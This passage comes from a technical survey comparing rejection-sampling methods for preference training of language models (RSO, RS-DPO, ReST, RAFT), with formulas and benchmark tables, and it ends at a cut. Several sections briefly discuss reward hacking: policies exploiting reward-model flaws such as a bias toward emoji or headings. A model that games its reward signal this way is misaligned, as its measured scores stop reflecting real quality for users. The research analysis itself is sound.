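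ReST at a threshold of 0.7 kept four answers to the easy prompt and none to the hard one. RSO takes the same number from each, so a prompt's general level of reward, which is arbitrary, doesn't affect how much the prompt contributes to training. But RSO also can't skip a prompt when all the sampled answers are bad, so it still chooses eight of them and marks four as winners.

### What a pool of 64 can reach

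A finite pool limits how much more likely the algorithm can make an answer than it is under the SFT policy, a limit the target policy does not have. The algorithm can choose only among the answers it has drawn, so the chance of picking a given answer from 64 draws is at most 64 times its probability under the SFT policy. Keeping eight answers lowers the limit to a factor of eight. The algorithm then keeps one candidate in eight on average, so even an answer that it keeps whenever it appears is only eight times as common among the kept answers as in the SFT policy's output.

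Suppose the rewards of the SFT policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying it by exp(r/β) shifts the mean to 1/β, so at β = 0.5 the target policy's answers have an average reward of 2. The best eight of 64 draws average only about 1.6, so no rule that keeps eight of the 64 can match the target policy here. At β = 1 the target average is 1, which such a rule can easily reach.

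RSO falls short in its later passes, which accept low-reward answers more readily. If the best of the 64 answers scores 2.4, which is close to the usual value, the first pass at β = 0.5 accepts about 3.5 answers, and the other four or five must come from later passes. An answer with a reward of 1 has a 6% chance of being accepted in the first pass, but a 30% chance once the highest remaining reward has dropped to 1.6.

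The sample maximum stands in for the highest reward that any answer could get. If the true maximum were 5, exact rejection sampling at β = 0.5 would accept about one draw in 3,000. Using the highest reward among the 64 samples instead makes acceptance far more common, but it under-represents the rare answers that would have scored higher.

Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Uniform Race* for the simpler task of returning one answer from N draws. If M is too small, the acceptance probability is capped at 1 for the best answers, so they turn up less often than they should. If M is too large, the procedure may reject all N draws. Shin et al. prove that, in the worst case, any selection rule's output distribution differs from the target by at least (1 − 1/C)^N, where C is the largest ratio of target to starting probability. The error is measured as the largest difference in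 the probability that the two distributions give to any set of answers. With 64 draws, this lower bound is about 0.1% when C is 10, 53% when C is 100 and 94% when C is 1,000. The worst case occurs when a valuable answer is so rare that it probably never appears among the N draws.

Their own rule needs no M. It divides each answer's exp(r/β) by a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the answer with the highest result. They prove that its error relative to the target is never larger than that of soft best-of-N, the weighted random choice described in the background section. Suppose the SFT policy gives two answers equally often and the target probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. With two draws, the error is 1/12 for their rule and 1/8 for soft best-of-N. Each extra draw cuts their rule's error to a third, while the error of soft best-of-N falls only in proportion to 1/N as N grows. RSO's first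 pass is closely related, because it accepts exactly the answers whose result exceeds the largest exp(r/β) in the pool. But the proofs cover a single returned answer, and RSO needs at least two.

The number of draws needed grows quickly as β falls. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the target policy and soft best-of-N:

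KL ≤ sinh²(1 / (2β)) / N

For rewards that run from 0 to 1, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after 14 draws at β = 0.5, but only after about 55,000 at β = 0.1. The rewards in the two-prompt example span 5 points, so β = 0.5 there is equivalent to β = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and needs about 55,000 draws for the same guarantee. Fewer draws may be enough in practice, since the bound covers every possible arrangement of rewards in that range.

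Xiong and colleagues propose reaching a distant target in several steps. If the rewards span 5 points, the target policy at β = 0.5 favours the best answer over the worst by an extra factor of about 22,000. Five equal steps would each need a factor of only 7.4, so acceptance would be much more common at every step. However, each intermediate policy has to be trained before anyone can sample from it, so this approach needs several rounds of training instead of one. Xiong and colleagues report that their methods, including this one, outperform both DPO and RSO.

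Missing the target distribution doesn't always make the answers worse. Shin and colleagues tested their rule on school mathematics problems using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with a fixed set of responses to each problem so they could calculate the target policy exactly. On the problem they show in detail, the selection rules at β = 0.15 differed visibly in how closely they matched the target, but with enough draws they all picked correct answers almost as often as the target policy would. At β = 0.85, the better match brought accuracy closer to the target's with fewer draws. These results concern answers returned to users and may not hold for training pairs.

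### The choice of β and γ

Liu and colleagues recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and robust, and a larger one otherwise. In practice, they chose β by experiment, using a 770-million-parameter policy and Reddit TL;DR, a collection of forum posts with summaries. With γ fixed at 0.05, they tried β at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the best results. With β fixed at 0.5, they tried γ at 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.05 was best.

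Both sweeps measured how often the reward model preferred the trained policy's summary to a human-written one. The same reward model had selected and labelled the training pairs. Liu and colleagues say top-k selection (β = 0) causes reward hacking, but a policy that hacks the reward model should do well on this measure, and β = 0 did worse than β = 0.5. Something else must explain at least part of the difference. For example, the top eight of 64 answers have similar scores, so their pairs may contain less contrast and noisier labels.

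The sweeps also fit poorly with the statistical argument for RSO. When the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, the DPO loss with scale γ is lowest for a policy proportional to π_sft · exp(r/γ). The pairs come from the policy being estimated only if γ equals β, as in the original DPO derivation. Liu and colleagues tested two matched settings, β = γ = 0.5 and β = γ = 0.05, and both did worse than β = 0.5 with γ = 0.05. For two answers whose rewards differ by one point, minimising the loss at γ = 0.05 would multiply the odds in favour of the better one by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, while sampling at β = 0.5 multiplies them by 7.4.

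Training never reaches that point, because if the higher-scoring answer always receives the chosen label, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the policy favors that answer more strongly over the other. The resulting policy therefore depends on when training stops, and Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that the reward model rated highest. Sampling good answers may well help, but that cannot be because the pairs come from exactly the policy that the loss is estimating.

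These values are a rough guide at best, because the sweeps tested settings a factor of ten apart, varied one parameter at a time, and covered a single task. The best β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on selection as halving β. A value of 0.5 therefore won't necessarily suit a different reward model.

RSO's sampling works with other losses too. Liu and colleagues also tried a hinge loss:

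L_hinge = max(0, 1 − γ log [π(y_w | x) / π_sft(y_w | x)] + γ log [π(y_l | x) / π_sft(y_l | x)])

The DPO loss keeps pushing the chosen and rejected answers apart, but more weakly as the gap between them grows. The hinge loss drops to zero once the chosen answer's log ratio exceeds the rejected answer's by 1/γ, which is 20 at γ = 0.05. In the RSO paper's human evaluation, neither loss had a clear advantage when the pairs came from RSO's sampling.

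Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, therefore treat RSO's sampling as a component that developers can add to or remove from any DPO-style method. They sort the features of such methods into seven kinds, including this sampling, which only RSO uses among the ten earlier methods they compare. The final recipe they recommend does not include it.

### Are best-of-N and ReST special cases?

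The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits RSO with a principled account of how rejection sampling relates to other preference-learning methods. As part of that account, Liu and colleagues claim that earlier selection methods are special cases of their algorithm.

The claim holds for top-k-over-N. When β is near zero and there are no ties, each pass accepts only the best remaining answer, so eight passes collect the top eight. Setting k = 1 gives best-of-N. When β is very large, the algorithm accepts every candidate, so it keeps the first eight draws from the SFT policy.

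Liu and colleagues also describe ReST as selecting the top k candidates, but ReST keeps whatever exceeds its threshold, which may be every answer to a prompt or none. RSO cannot reproduce this with any value of β, because it always accepts the best answer and treats two prompts with the same reward differences alike. Even within a prompt, no single β works, since equal weights above the threshold would require an infinite β and zero weight below it would require β to be zero.

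When answers are simply right or wrong, keeping every correct solution, as ReST-EM does up to its limit of ten, is close to rejection sampling in the statistical sense. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, consider a model that writes out its reasoning before its final answer. Their target is the distribution of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, so the acceptance probability for a piece of reasoning is the chance that the correct answer follows from it. Because the reasoning largely determines the answer, that chance is usually close to 1 for reasoning that produced a correct answer and close to 0 otherwise.

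RSO would fill its quota on such problems mostly with wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and only three of 64 answers are correct. The first pass at β = 0.5 accepts the three correct answers if it reaches them, and accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 14%. With 61 wrong answers, that alone is enough to fill the quota. If no answer is correct, the maximum reward is 0, so the algorithm accepts the first eight wrong answers, whereas a filter would keep nothing for that prompt.

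Yao and colleagues point out that filtering a fixed number of draws per prompt fills the training data with easy problems, because the model solves those more often. They instead set the number of draws for each prompt based on its acceptance rate and the size of its training gradient. In their math experiments, this made training converge two to four times as fast as it did with ordinary RAFT.

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, offer a framework that does cover all these rules. They call it GRAFT, and although they apply it to image generators, the central result holds for any generative model. A rule may accept an answer with any probability that rises, or at least doesn't fall, with its reward and its rank in the pool. By Bayes' rule, the accepted answers then follow

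π_accepted(y | x) ∝ π_sft(y | x) · P(accept | y)

As with ReST's filter, the acceptance probability takes the place of exp(r/β) in the target policy. The accepted answers therefore solve the standard objective for a reshaped reward, which is β times the logarithm of the acceptance probability. Below, F is an answer's reward percentile, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

| Rule | Chance of keeping an answer | Reshaped reward divided by β |
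|---|---|---|
| Statistical rejection sampling | exp((r − r_max)/β) | r/β, minus a constant |
| Best-of-N | F^(N−1) | (N − 1) log F |
| Top k of N | Chance that fewer than k of the other N − 1 answers score higher | Logarithm of that chance |
| ReST's threshold | 1 above t, otherwise 0 | 0 above t, otherwise minus infinity |

Only statistical rejection sampling leaves the reward unchanged, apart from a constant that has no effect. Top-k selection behaves like a blurred percentile threshold. When it keeps eight of 64 answers, it almost always selects one at the 95th percentile, selects one near the 87th about half the time, and almost never selects one at the median. RSO as Liu and colleagues ran it falls between the first and third rows. The chance of acceptance in each pass rises exponentially with reward, but the fixed quota of eight makes an answer's overall chance of selection depend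 on the rest of the pool.

The unification does not by itself show that a selection rule is good, because any distribution over the SFT policy's answers solves the standard objective for some reward. It is useful because it shows that the reshaped reward never ranks a worse answer above a better one. It also describes what a model learns by imitating the accepted answers, which is how Anil and colleagues train. RSO instead uses half of its accepted answers as examples of what to avoid, so its final policy would not match the distribution it sampled from even if sampling were perfect.

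## RS-DPO: keeping pairs whose reward gap exceeds a threshold

RSO samples 64 answers to each prompt but trains on only four pairs. Khaki and colleagues at Amazon proposed RS-DPO in February 2024 to get more comparisons from fewer answers. It samples 16 answers to each prompt, which can form 120 pairs, and keeps every pair in which one answer's reward exceeds the other's by more than a set threshold.

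The RS-DPO paper argues that earlier methods make poor use of the model's own answers. Fine-tuning on the best of 16 answers ignores the other 15, although the reward model has already scored them. DPO also learns from worse answers, but its pairs often come from people or other language models, so training partly copies those writers instead of correcting the SFT policy's behaviour. PPO trains on the model's own answers, but it needs several models in memory and is sensitive to its settings. RS-DPO does all its sampling and scoring before training, then uses the ordinary DPO loss.

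### From 16 answers to a set of pairs

The SFT policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and a pointwise reward model scores each one. For every two answers, the algorithm checks whether

σ((r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / τ) > η

where y_w is the higher-scoring answer. If so, the pair joins the training set with y_w as the chosen answer and y_l as the rejected one. A prompt can contribute many pairs, or none if its answers all score alike. (The pseudo-code in the paper's first version checked each pair in one order only, so it would miss any pair whose better answer came second. Khaki and colleagues check both orders in the second version, which reports the same results.)

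The temperature τ and the threshold η amount to a single setting, because solving the inequality for the gap gives

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) > τ log[η / (1 − η)]

At τ = 1, thresholds η of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 require reward gaps above 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20. Lowering τ to 0.8 while keeping η at 0.85 reduces the required gap to 1.39, which selects almost exactly the same pairs as η = 0.80 at τ = 1.

When τ is 1, the sigmoid is the Bradley-Terry probability, and η is the lowest acceptable probability that a person would agree with the label. This interpretation of η holds only if the reward model is well calibrated, and Bai and colleagues found good calibration mainly on answers like those in the training data. Khaki and colleagues therefore advise developers to use prompts similar to those the reward model was trained on.

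### A fixed rule with no target distribution

RS-DPO is not rejection sampling in the statistical sense. Once the answers have scores, nothing about the selection is random, and the kept answers do not follow the target policy. If g is the required gap and y′ is another answer from the SFT policy, an answer's share of the kept pairs is proportional to

π_sft(y | x) · P(|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| > g)

The second factor is large for very good and very bad answers and small for those in the middle, whereas the target policy favours only the good ones.

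*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by applying RSO's acceptance rule to reward gaps instead of rewards. It accepts a pair with probability exp((gap − largest gap) / β). This always keeps the pair with the largest gap, so every prompt contributes at least one pair, whereas RS-DPO can drop a prompt entirely. In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned when to reason before calling a shopping tool. The model made 89% of its tool calls correctly when training included an extra next-token loss and 64% without it, so selection was not enough by itself. The experiments did not compare the rule with a fixed threshold.

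### The two example prompts

The easy and hard prompts from the background section have the same reward gaps, so RS-DPO selects the same pairs from both. Of the 28 possible pairs, it keeps 19 at η = 0.80, 16 at η = 0.85 and 11 at η = 0.90. At η = 0.85, the easy prompt's answers appear in the training set as follows:

| Reward | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
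| Pairs in which it is chosen | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs in which it is rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The worst answer appears more often than any other. Some winners are also mediocre, because the rule depends only on the gap. For example, it keeps the pair in which an answer with reward 0 beats one with reward −2, which teaches the model to prefer a poor answer to a worse one.

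The other pairs offset much of this effect. At the start of training, the DPO loss weights every pair equally, so the push on an answer depends on its wins minus its losses. The answer with reward 0 wins once and loses three times, so the loss pushes it downward overall. It pushes the top four answers upward and the bottom four downward.

A theorem by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, points the same way. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

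π_sft(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/γ)

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. An answer therefore gains probability if it is chosen more often than it is rejected, relative to the other answers. The theorem assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent, which is not true of RS-DPO, so it is only a rough guide here.

This protection weakens when a developer trains on a random subset of the pairs, because the pair of 0 over −2 may then be the only one left for its prompt. It also does little when every answer to a prompt is bad, because RS-DPO sets no minimum score for the winner. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that pairs with a high-scoring winner trained much better models than pairs with similar gaps but a low-scoring winner.

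### The Llama-2 experiments

Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 9,000 conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection written by volunteers, and used the result as the SFT policy throughout. They drew 10,300 prompts from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH data and 12,193 from the data that Nakano and colleagues collected for WebGPT, both of which contain human comparisons. They ran DPO for four passes over the pairs with γ = 0.1, using LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights.

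The main reward model had 6.9 billion parameters and had been trained on a broad mix of preference data, including both of these sets. GPT-4 judged the results on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, it graded answers to 80 two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, it compared answers to 300 questions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

Several baselines differ from RS-DPO only in the pairs they use. Best-vs-worst pairs the highest-scoring of the 16 answers with the lowest-scoring one. Best-vs-random pairs the highest-scoring answer with a random one from the other 15. Another baseline trains on the original pairs and labels from the dataset. The results on HH prompts were as follows, with standard errors for AlpacaEval:

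| Training | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | – | 5.12 | 60.2 ± 2.8 |
| Original pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3 ± 2.8 |
| Best-vs-random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 ± 2.6 |
| Best-vs-worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 ± 2.6 |
| PPO | – | 5.22 | 69.2 ± 2.7 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 ± 2.5 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 ± 2.5 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 ± 2.3 |

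RS-DPO did best on both benchmarks at every threshold while keeping only a small share of all possible pairs, from 1% at η = 0.90 to 5% at η = 0.80. If rewards followed the same normal distribution for every prompt and 5% of pairs passed at 0.80, only about 0.2% would pass at 0.90. The actual share was five times that, which suggests that many of the pairs came from prompts with widely spread scores or from a few answers with extreme scores.

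For WebGPT prompts, Khaki and colleagues trained a second reward model of the same size on WebGPT comparisons alone. They consider it weaker than the first.

| Training | Pairs, weaker reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Pairs, main reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-random | 12,193 | 5.04 | 69.9 ± 2.7 | not run | – | – |
| Best-vs-worst | 12,193 | 5.24 | 69.2 ± 2.7 | not run | – | – |
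| PPO | – | 4.95 | 65.2 ± 2.7 | – | 5.11 | 69.8 ± 2.7 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 3,449 | 5.13 | 68.9 ± 2.7 | 12,611 | 5.35 | 71.9 ± 2.6 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 11,458 | 5.24 | 72.3 ± 2.6 | 33,755 | 5.35 | 74.9 ± 2.5 |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 29,698 | 5.31 | 72.9 ± 2.6 | 70,510 | 5.20 | 67.6 ± 2.7 |

Training on the original WebGPT pairs, which needs no reward model, gave 5.14 on MT-Bench and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

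Khaki and colleagues did not compare RS-DPO with RSO on either set of prompts, although they describe their own method as less resource-intensive and criticise the RSO paper for leaving out PPO and standard benchmarks.

### Is RS-DPO better than best-vs-worst?

Khaki and colleagues say that RS-DPO consistently outperforms the alternatives. The evidence that it beats PPO and the original pairs is fairly good, although they ran PPO with the policy and reward model compressed to 8 bits to fit in memory, which may have hurt PPO's performance. The evidence that it beats best-vs-worst is much weaker.

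On HH prompts, RS-DPO scored 1.3, 1.7 and 7.2 points higher than best-vs-worst on AlpacaEval at the three thresholds. The standard error of each difference is about 3.5 points if the two methods' errors are independent, so only the largest lead exceeds two standard errors, and it barely does. The MT-Bench scores have no standard errors. RS-DPO's MT-Bench lead at η = 0.90 came entirely from the second turn (4.91 against 4.61), since best-vs-worst scored higher on the first (6.06 against 5.96).

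RS-DPO also had more training data in all of these runs. To control for this, Khaki and colleagues cut the η = 0.90 dataset to 10,300 pairs, the same number as best-vs-worst. The MT-Bench score fell from 5.44 to 5.37, compared with 5.34 for best-vs-worst. They conclude that the number of pairs has no effect and that RS-DPO still performs better, but a lead of 0.03 on 80 questions is too small to support that.

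The RS-DPO paper also reports an equal-sized run on WebGPT prompts, which scored 5.35. This run used the main reward model, and the paper has no best-vs-worst run with that model to compare it with. The closest comparison uses the weaker reward model, where RS-DPO at η = 0.85 had slightly fewer pairs than best-vs-worst. Both scored 5.24 on MT-Bench. RS-DPO led by 3.2 points on AlpacaEval, less than one standard error of the difference.

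RS-DPO has three scores on each benchmark, one per threshold, and each baseline has one, so comparing RS-DPO's best score with a baseline's favors RS-DPO. The choice of threshold can determine whether RS-DPO beats a baseline. With the weaker reward model, RS-DPO at η = 0.90 scored below best-vs-worst on both benchmarks. With the main reward model, RS-DPO at η = 0.80 did worse on both than fine-tuning on the best answers alone.

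The differences may be small partly because the datasets overlap. Whenever RS-DPO keeps any pair for a prompt, it also keeps the best-vs-worst pair, which has the largest gap. With equal numbers of pairs, RS-DPO mainly replaces pairs from prompts whose answers have similar scores with extra pairs from prompts whose answers' scores differ more.

Pan and colleagues cite the similar results of best-vs-worst and best-vs-random as evidence that the choice of rejected answer matters little. The AlpacaEval scores fit that view, differing by no more than 2.5 points on either set of prompts. On MT-Bench, however, best-vs-random scored lower than best-vs-worst, by 0.27 on HH and 0.20 on WebGPT, and fell below the untrained SFT policy both times. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random choice sometimes labels a good answer as rejected, which makes training noisy.

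### More pairs or more training?

Khaki and colleagues varied η and τ in separate experiments on HH prompts, but both only change the required gap. Sorted by that gap, all seven runs form a single sweep:

| Required gap | Setting | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.386 | η = 0.80, τ = 1 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 ± 2.3 |
| 1.388 | η = 0.85, τ = 0.8 | 63,796 | 5.31 | 77.3 ± 2.4 |
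| 1.56 | η = 0.85, τ = 0.9 | 45,668 | 5.51 | 76.9 ± 2.4 |
| 1.73 | η = 0.85, τ = 1 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 ± 2.5 |
| 1.91 | η = 0.85, τ = 1.1 | 22,951 | 5.40 | 71.0 ± 2.6 |
| 2.08 | η = 0.85, τ = 1.2 | 16,160 | 5.43 | 71.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2.20 | η = 0.90, τ = 1 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 ± 2.5 |

The datasets in the top two rows differ by only 142 pairs, so the two runs are nearly the same experiment. Their scores still differ by 0.05 on MT-Bench and 2.3 points on AlpacaEval. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that chance alone could produce several of the differences that Khaki and colleagues interpret, including the 0.03 lead over best-vs-worst.

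The AlpacaEval win rate mostly rises with the number of pairs, from 71–74% with fewer than 25,000 pairs to 77–80% with about 64,000. MT-Bench scores show no such trend, and the two largest datasets have the lowest scores. Khaki and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which a lower threshold adds variety but also admits pairs of similar quality, which are harder to learn from. With the main reward model, lowering the threshold η from 0.85 to 0.80 cut the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.4 points on WebGPT prompts but raised it by 5.5 on HH prompts.

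More pairs also meant more training. Four passes in batches of 64 come to about 640 updates for best-vs-worst and about 4,000 for RS-DPO at η = 0.80. The larger gain on AlpacaEval might therefore come from the extra pairs, smaller gaps or longer optimisation against the reward model. It might also come from longer answers, which tend to do better on the original AlpacaEval. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a length-corrected win rate. Training on 10,300 random pairs from the η = 0.80 dataset would have helped separate these explanations, but Khaki and colleagues only cut down the η = 0.90 datasets, which were already close to that size.

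Later experiments suggest that adding more pairs for the same prompts helps little. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that, in tests on 64,000 prompts, adding pairs for each prompt brought no significant gain, but adding new prompts did. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a much smaller test on writing sonnets. Training on 65 pairs from 65 prompts improved slightly on the SFT model, while training on 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no improvement. Neither test filtered pairs as RS-DPO does, but both suggest that, with a fixed budget, it is better to add new prompts before extra pairs.

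Searching all the pairs might still help a developer find a better one. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) kept one pair per prompt, but they searched all the pairs that five answers can form for one with a large reward gap between otherwise similar answers. Compared with best-vs-worst pairing, this left the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat unchanged at 22.4% and raised that of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model from 22.8% to 24.8%.

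### Does the threshold protect against a weaker reward model?

Khaki and colleagues also claim that RS-DPO is less sensitive than PPO to the quality of the reward model. A plausible reason is that a reward model that separates answers poorly supplies fewer labels, because the threshold removes the pairs whose ranking is least certain under that model. The weaker reward model's scores were closer together, so at η = 0.85 it produced 11,458 pairs from the WebGPT prompts, compared with 33,755 for the main model.

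Switching to the weaker reward model lowered PPO's scores by 0.16 on MT-Bench and 4.7 points on AlpacaEval. It lowered RS-DPO's scores by 0.22 and 3.0 points at η = 0.90, and by 0.11 and 2.6 points at η = 0.85. At η = 0.80, RS-DPO scored higher with the weaker reward model on both benchmarks. All the AlpacaEval changes are within 1.5 standard errors, and each setting had only one training run, so the experiment cannot show that RS-DPO is more robust than PPO.

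It was also a mild test. The weaker reward model had trained on comparisons of answers to the same kind of question, and Khaki and colleagues judge its quality by the narrower spread of its scores without reporting its accuracy. That spread depends partly on the scale a reward model learns, so the same η can remove many pairs with one model and few with another. A threshold also cannot filter out pairs that the reward model misranks by a wide margin. If a reward model strongly overrates emoji, as Dong and colleagues' did, pairs in which only one answer has emoji will have large gaps and pass the threshold.

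### Later uses of a minimum gap

More recent projects often keep the minimum gap but pair only the best and worst answers to each prompt. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes this as a way to limit the effect of reward-model errors. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) applies it to four answers per prompt, requiring a gap of at least 1.0 on a score that combines a judge model's ratings with the answer's language and length.

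Some projects also set a minimum score, since RS-DPO can keep pairs in which even the better answer is mediocre. For its helpfulness data, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) requires the best of four answers to score above 6 and to beat the worst by at least 2 points. It also drops pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model does not just learn to prefer a certain length. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on models that read text from images, stays closer to RS-DPO by comparing all five answers to each input with one another, which gave 237,260 candidate pairs. It then removes pairs with very small gaps and pairs in which both answers score below 800 out of 1,000.

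## Whether rejected answers add anything to training

ReST and RAFT discard low-scoring answers. RSO and RS-DPO pair them with better answers to the same prompts and train the model to make the low-scoring answers less likely.

### What each loss does with a bad answer

The next-token loss raises the probability of the answers in the training set and lowers the probability of all others regardless of quality, so a harmful answer and a good one that narrowly missed the cut both go down. The DPO loss specifically pushes down the rejected answer. In a toy model, each complete answer has its own adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. One step on the next-token loss raises the selected answer's score and lowers each other answer's score in proportion to its current probability. One step on the DPO loss raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's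 score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged.

The best argument for positive-only training is its simplicity and robustness. The loss has a clear target, a model that reproduces the selected answers. DPO's loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it also falls if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one becomes one tenth as likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has scored. Dong and colleagues add that RAFT needs less memory than PPO, and that developers can improve its training data with any technique that produces better answers, such as a better prompt.

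One argument for training on pairs is that a rejected answer from the SFT policy is a mistake the model actually makes. Another is that imitating only the best answers limits improvement. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on average, and a model that imitates those answers perfectly gets no further until someone samples again. Training on pairs can take the model beyond the better answer because it uses the difference between the two.

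Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed the effect of rejected answers in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by counting bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1.

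Training on answers that all had fewer headings than the model's own still taught it to use more headings, which imitation could not have done. But this effect is also risky, because it pushed the model far beyond its training data, which contained nothing like an answer with 81 headings. If a reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers with more headings for no good reason, training on pairs could exaggerate that bias in the same way.

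### ReST and RAFT as baselines for RSO

Liu and colleagues compared RSO with both positive-only methods, using a 770-million-parameter policy. A larger language model, PaLM 2-L, judged each trained model's answers against reference answers from the fine-tuning data. The win rates were as follows:

| Training | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReST, one step at t = 0.7 | 34.4 | 15.6 |
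| RAFT | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO loss, pairs from the SFT policy | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| DPO loss, pairs from RSO's sampling | 71.9 | 41.0 |

These figures are weak evidence against ReST. The baseline filtered once, at 0.7, the loosest threshold in ReST's schedule. Liu and colleagues took that threshold from the ReST paper and allowed one round of sampling because RSO also ran for one. Equal sampling is fair, but the baseline left out ReST's later, stricter filtering steps, which reuse the same samples.

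RAFT's results also suggest that the loose filter hurt ReST. RAFT ignores rejected answers too, but it beat ReST by 19 points on summaries. That is slightly more than RSO's lead over RAFT, so how a method selects good answers can matter about as much as whether it uses rejected ones. In dialogue, RAFT led ReST by only 9 points, while RSO led RAFT by 16.

Comparing RAFT with the DPO loss on pairs from the SFT policy is more informative, since neither uses RSO's sampling method. DPO on these pairs scored about 15 points higher on both tasks. But the two differed in their loss as well as their data. DPO measures every change against the SFT policy, which discourages some kinds of drift, while the next-token loss makes no such comparison. DPO also used eight answers to each prompt, whereas RAFT used one.

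Training on rejected answers did not always give better results. DPO trained on the original human comparisons, whose answers came from other models, won 67.7% of the time on summaries but only 24.0% in dialogue, where it did slightly worse than RAFT.

### The same best answers, alone and in pairs

In a cleaner test, Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and in a separate run paired those same answers with the worst ones and trained with DPO. The WebGPT results below use the weaker of their two reward models.

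| Training | HH prompts: MT-Bench | HH prompts: AlpacaEval (%) | WebGPT prompts: MT-Bench | WebGPT prompts: AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 5.12 | 60.2 | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Best answers alone | 4.84 | 60.2 | 5.15 | 68.2 |
| Best answers paired with worst | 5.34 | 72.5 | 5.24 | 69.2 |

On HH prompts, adding the rejected answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 12.3 points, more than three standard errors of the difference. On WebGPT prompts, it raised the win rate by one point, which could easily be chance. With the stronger reward model, training on only the best WebGPT answers reached 5.23 and 71.0%, close to RS-DPO's 5.35 and 71.9% at its strictest threshold.

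Khaki and colleagues attribute the weak results of positive-only training partly to the 15 unused answers and partly to overfitting. The HH scores suggest that overfitting, or some other fault in the training run, played a part. Ignoring the bad answers could explain a small improvement, but not why training on the model's own best answers would push its MT-Bench score below that of the SFT policy. A better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap considerably.

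Geng and colleagues controlled for the effect of the loss by reversing the preference pairs. They collected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 50,000 prompts, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. The original model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning it on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, while using DPO to prefer those answers over a 3-billion-parameter model's answers raised it to 64.3. DPO with the labels reversed gave an average of 63.2. Both DPO runs used the same loss and reference model, so the benefit depended on which answers the model learned to avoid.

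However, the answers in that experiment were unfiltered. Fine-tuning a model on its own typical answers gives it nothing better to imitate, whereas ReST and RAFT select answers better than the model's average. In the headings experiment, fine-tuning on answers with nine headings, more than the model normally used, raised its average to 24.6. Rejected answers are therefore most valuable when the available good answers are no better than what the model already writes.

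Developers of strong models may often be in that position. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, an open model from a larger company, made the Olmo model worse. DPO training did improve the model when it paired the same kind of reasoning with much poorer attempts by a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neither answer in these pairs came from the model being trained, so the result is stronger evidence for learning from contrast in general than for RSO or RS-DPO.

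### RAFT and GRPO on problems with checkable answers

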